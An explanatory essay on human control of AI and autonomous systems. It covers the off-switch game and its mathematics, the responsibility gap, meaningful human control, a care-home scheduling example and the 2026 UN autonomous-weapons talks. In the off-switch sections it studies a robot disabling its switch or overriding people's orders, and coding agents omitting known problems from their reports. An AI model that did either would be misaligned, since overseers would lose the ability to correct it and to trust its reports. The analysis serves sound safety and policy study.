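In their model, a robot is considering one action, which is worth U to a person. The robot aims to do what is best for that person but doesn't know U exactly. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. A person who knows U and chooses sensibly allows the action only when U is above zero, so waiting is worth max(U, 0) in each case, and on average E[max(U, 0)]. Without the person,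 the robot has to choose on its average estimate, which is worth max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worse:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The proof is that max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least the average of U and at least 0. If the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative, waiting is strictly better.

Suppose, for example, that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The robot's options depend on who is answering:

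| What happens | Average value |
|---|---|
| The robot acts without asking | 7.00 |
| The person stops every bad action and no good ones | 9.00 |
| The person stops 13.6% of bad actions and no good ones | 7.27 |
| The person stops 13.6% of bad actions and 5% of good ones | 6.82 |
| The person decides by tossing a coin | 3.50 |

The 13.6 percent is the share of planted dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused. A person that inattentive still adds a little, 0.27, if they never refuse a good action. Once they refuse more than about 3 percent of good actions, the robot serves them better by not asking. The coin example shows why the person has to know something. If the robot could learn nothing about U from being switched off, it would have no reason to preserve the switch.

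Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive the incentive to wait, Δ, when the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the action's value. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random. The robot should wait when the first term is larger.

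### What the off-switch model takes for granted

The robot has to be uncertain by the right amount. Suppose the action in the example is still bad one time in ten, but the robot puts the chance at one in a hundred. The robot would then calculate that a person isn't worth asking if they refuse more than 2 percent of the good actions, even if they catch every bad one. Designers can't fix this by making the robot doubt everything, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose between, which makes it a bigger problem for agents with an open-ended range of actions.

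The person's judgment also has to be good enough for the machine to defer to. The same researchers give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Most people would agree about the toddler, but the same argument applies to any adult who makes enough mistakes, which is less comfortable to accept. On this model, a person keeps the veto as long as the machine calculates that the veto is useful, so it is closer to a right to be consulted than to control.

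Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a further loophole themselves. In their model, the robot can learn about U only from the person. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn about U from that source and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats this point and cites later work showing that when people make mistakes, a machine that acts on what they really want can serve them better than one that follows their orders.

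The model also assumes that the robot describes its plan honestly and then carries it out. Coding agents that leave known problems out of their reports don't meet this condition. The model subtracts nothing for asking, and the small gain of 0.27 would soon disappear if it counted the supervisor's time.

Later papers have refined the mathematics. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about beliefs and mistakes unrealistic, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics, whatever those beliefs and mistakes are. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that an earlier reformulation left out the robot's learning about the person's preferences, which was meant to be central. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists what a full solution would need.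 People must be able to turn the machine off safely, the machine must neither block the switch nor cause someone to press it, and it must still do its job the rest of the time.

A bigger gap lies between all these models and the agents people actually use. No one gave Summer Yue's agent a probability distribution over the value of her emails. Developers train language models to behave in certain ways, and they could reward deference directly. *The Veto Variable* credits Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with the idea that such training might produce a stable disposition to accept correction. The calculation would then matter less, but if the disposition holds only in situations that resemble the training, developers still face the problem of how the system behaves when nobody is testing it. The theorem is best read as showing that a system can, in principle, both pursue a goal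 and accept correction. In practice, people still need a switch that works whatever the machine calculates, like the one on Yue's computer.

### Can an accident be nobody's fault?

Control matters partly because people use it to decide whom to blame. The Key Largo jury could blame both the driver and the manufacturer, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with learning machines there will sometimes be nobody it is fair to blame.

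He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. With ordinary products, the instructions divide responsibility between the user and the manufacturer. Someone who burns the house down with a candle that worked normally is solely responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. This works because both sides know what a candle is supposed to do. A machine that rewrites its own rules while in use has no such fixed description, and neither the operator nor the maker can predict what it will do.

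One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. Another is a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a small child. He adds that a system learning by trial and error has to make errors, so a mistake doesn't prove that anyone built it badly. He doesn't think society will give up these machines.

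The fact that nobody could predict a particular accident doesn't show that nobody is responsible for it. The owner of a large dog can't predict which visitor it will bite, but knows that dogs bite. The maker of the robot dog could likewise have foreseen that a heavy toy that changes its own way of walking might hit somebody, and could have limited its speed. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer may be to blame for selling such machines without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate matter, but after an accident people often want to know whether the manufacturer was to blame.

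Other philosophers reject the responsibility gap for different reasons. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that the technology creates one. Kiener (2025) argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility, because many people share it. That fits the cases of 2026 fairly well. Responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face could be shared by the people who designed the tests, those who restarted them and those who missed the warnings. But a victim can still have nobody to sue if each responsible person can blame the others.

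Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, suspect that much of this repeats an older debate about what it means to hold someone responsible, including how much weight to give reactions such as resentment. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* accepts that gaps exist and argues that some are welcome. For example, one might prefer that no doctor had to feel guilty for choosing which of two patients gets the last bed, though the family of the patient who doesn't get it may disagree.

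Matthias mostly treats compensation and blame together, but separating them helps. A legislature can make manufacturers pay for harm even when they did nothing wrong, as many countries already do for defective products. Criminal guilt is harder to assign by legislation, because it usually requires that someone knew or intended something. The responsibility gap is therefore most serious where people want to punish someone, above all in war.

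### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control". The campaign group Article 36 used it for the principle that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars agreed, partly because the phrase did not specify what such control required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply a theory of what it requires.

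A person can be present in a system without controlling it. Someone whose job is to press a button when a light goes on is part of the system and causes what follows, but lacks the information and options to influence it. Control also doesn't have to be close in time or space. A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of the crash and still be responsible, because they decided earlier to drink and then drive.

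Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The system must also be disposed to act differently if the reasons or the facts were different, so getting the right result once isn't enough. They use the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

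Under their tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world, and also to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The same person has to meet both requirements. For example, if a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

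A system can pass both tests and still do terrible things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon can't obey the laws of war and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack. They count this as meaningful human control and the commander as guilty. If control counted as meaningful only when the outcome was good, the concept would be useless for assigning blame.

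The tracking condition has attracted more criticism. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) finds current accounts ambiguous, because "reasons" can mean the considerations that actually move people or those that ought to move them. The two differ when a commander is callous or a company is greedy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave it to society to decide whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to them. Some critics of autonomous weapons would find the account too permissive, since they insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. It is also hard to check what a system with an open range of actions would do in other circumstances, because testers can try only the circumstances they think of.

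### A rota for the night shift

Suppose the manager of a care home asks an agent to fill next month's night shifts as cheaply as possible and message the staff. One nurse never works Thursdays because she looks after her mother, and the previous manager recorded this in a notes field. The agent reads only the fields for contract hours and holidays. By chance, the March rota gives her no Thursday shifts, and everyone is pleased with it.

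The agent failed the tracking condition in March, even though nothing went wrong. If it had been short of staff on a Thursday, it would have assigned her the shift, because its procedure doesn't respond to the reason for leaving her out. A trial month wouldn't necessarily reveal this, just as Yue's small test inbox didn't reveal the fault in her agent.

In April the nurse gets a message at eleven at night telling her to come in on Thursday. Whether the tracing condition is met depends on who knows what. The software company's engineers know that the agent ignores the notes, but they regard the rota as the customer's responsibility. The manager accepts responsibility for the rota, but she assumes that a program clever enough to write friendly messages has read the notes. Each therefore meets only half of the condition.

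Asking the manager to approve the finished rota would help less than it seems, because she would see several hundred correctly filled boxes and no notes. It would be better if the company told customers which fields the agent reads, and if the agent asked her about anyone whose record contains a note. The manager would then know what she was responsible for, and would have perhaps five questions to answer instead of several hundred boxes to check. The nurse could still do nothing except complain, and both conditions could be met without anyone asking her.

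### The weapons talks at the end of 2026

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets after a person has activated it. The person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. This makes the tracing condition harder to meet, even if the commander is conscientious. The laws of war already apply to these weapons, and require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. But governments have not agreed on rules specific to autonomous weapons.

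The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's members agreed in 2013 to discuss the subject, and experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal group of government experts later took over. Its chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The report contains "elements for an instrument", which could form the basis of a treaty.

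In early 2026, delegates at talks on autonomous weapons were still arguing over how to word human control. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports that one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that did not allow for either meaningful human control or the draft's alternative, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (CAHJC). Others complained that language on predictability, traceability and reliability had been removed from the text. Without that language, a rule could require human control but let each army decide for itself whether it met the requirement.

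The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. In their joint statement *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules. About 100 countries also wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Some formal sessions had been cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine, where both sides in the war rely heavily on drones, among the countries that supported or would accept a new protocol.

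The talks ended on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two more years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The UN's secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants governments to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

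The main obstacle is that the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a mandate. In October, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations when it came before a committee of the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly can't impose a treaty on countries that don't want one. Some observers and former military officials therefore suggest preparing for talks outside the convention. Willing countries could agree on stricter rules there, probably without the United States, Russia or Israel.
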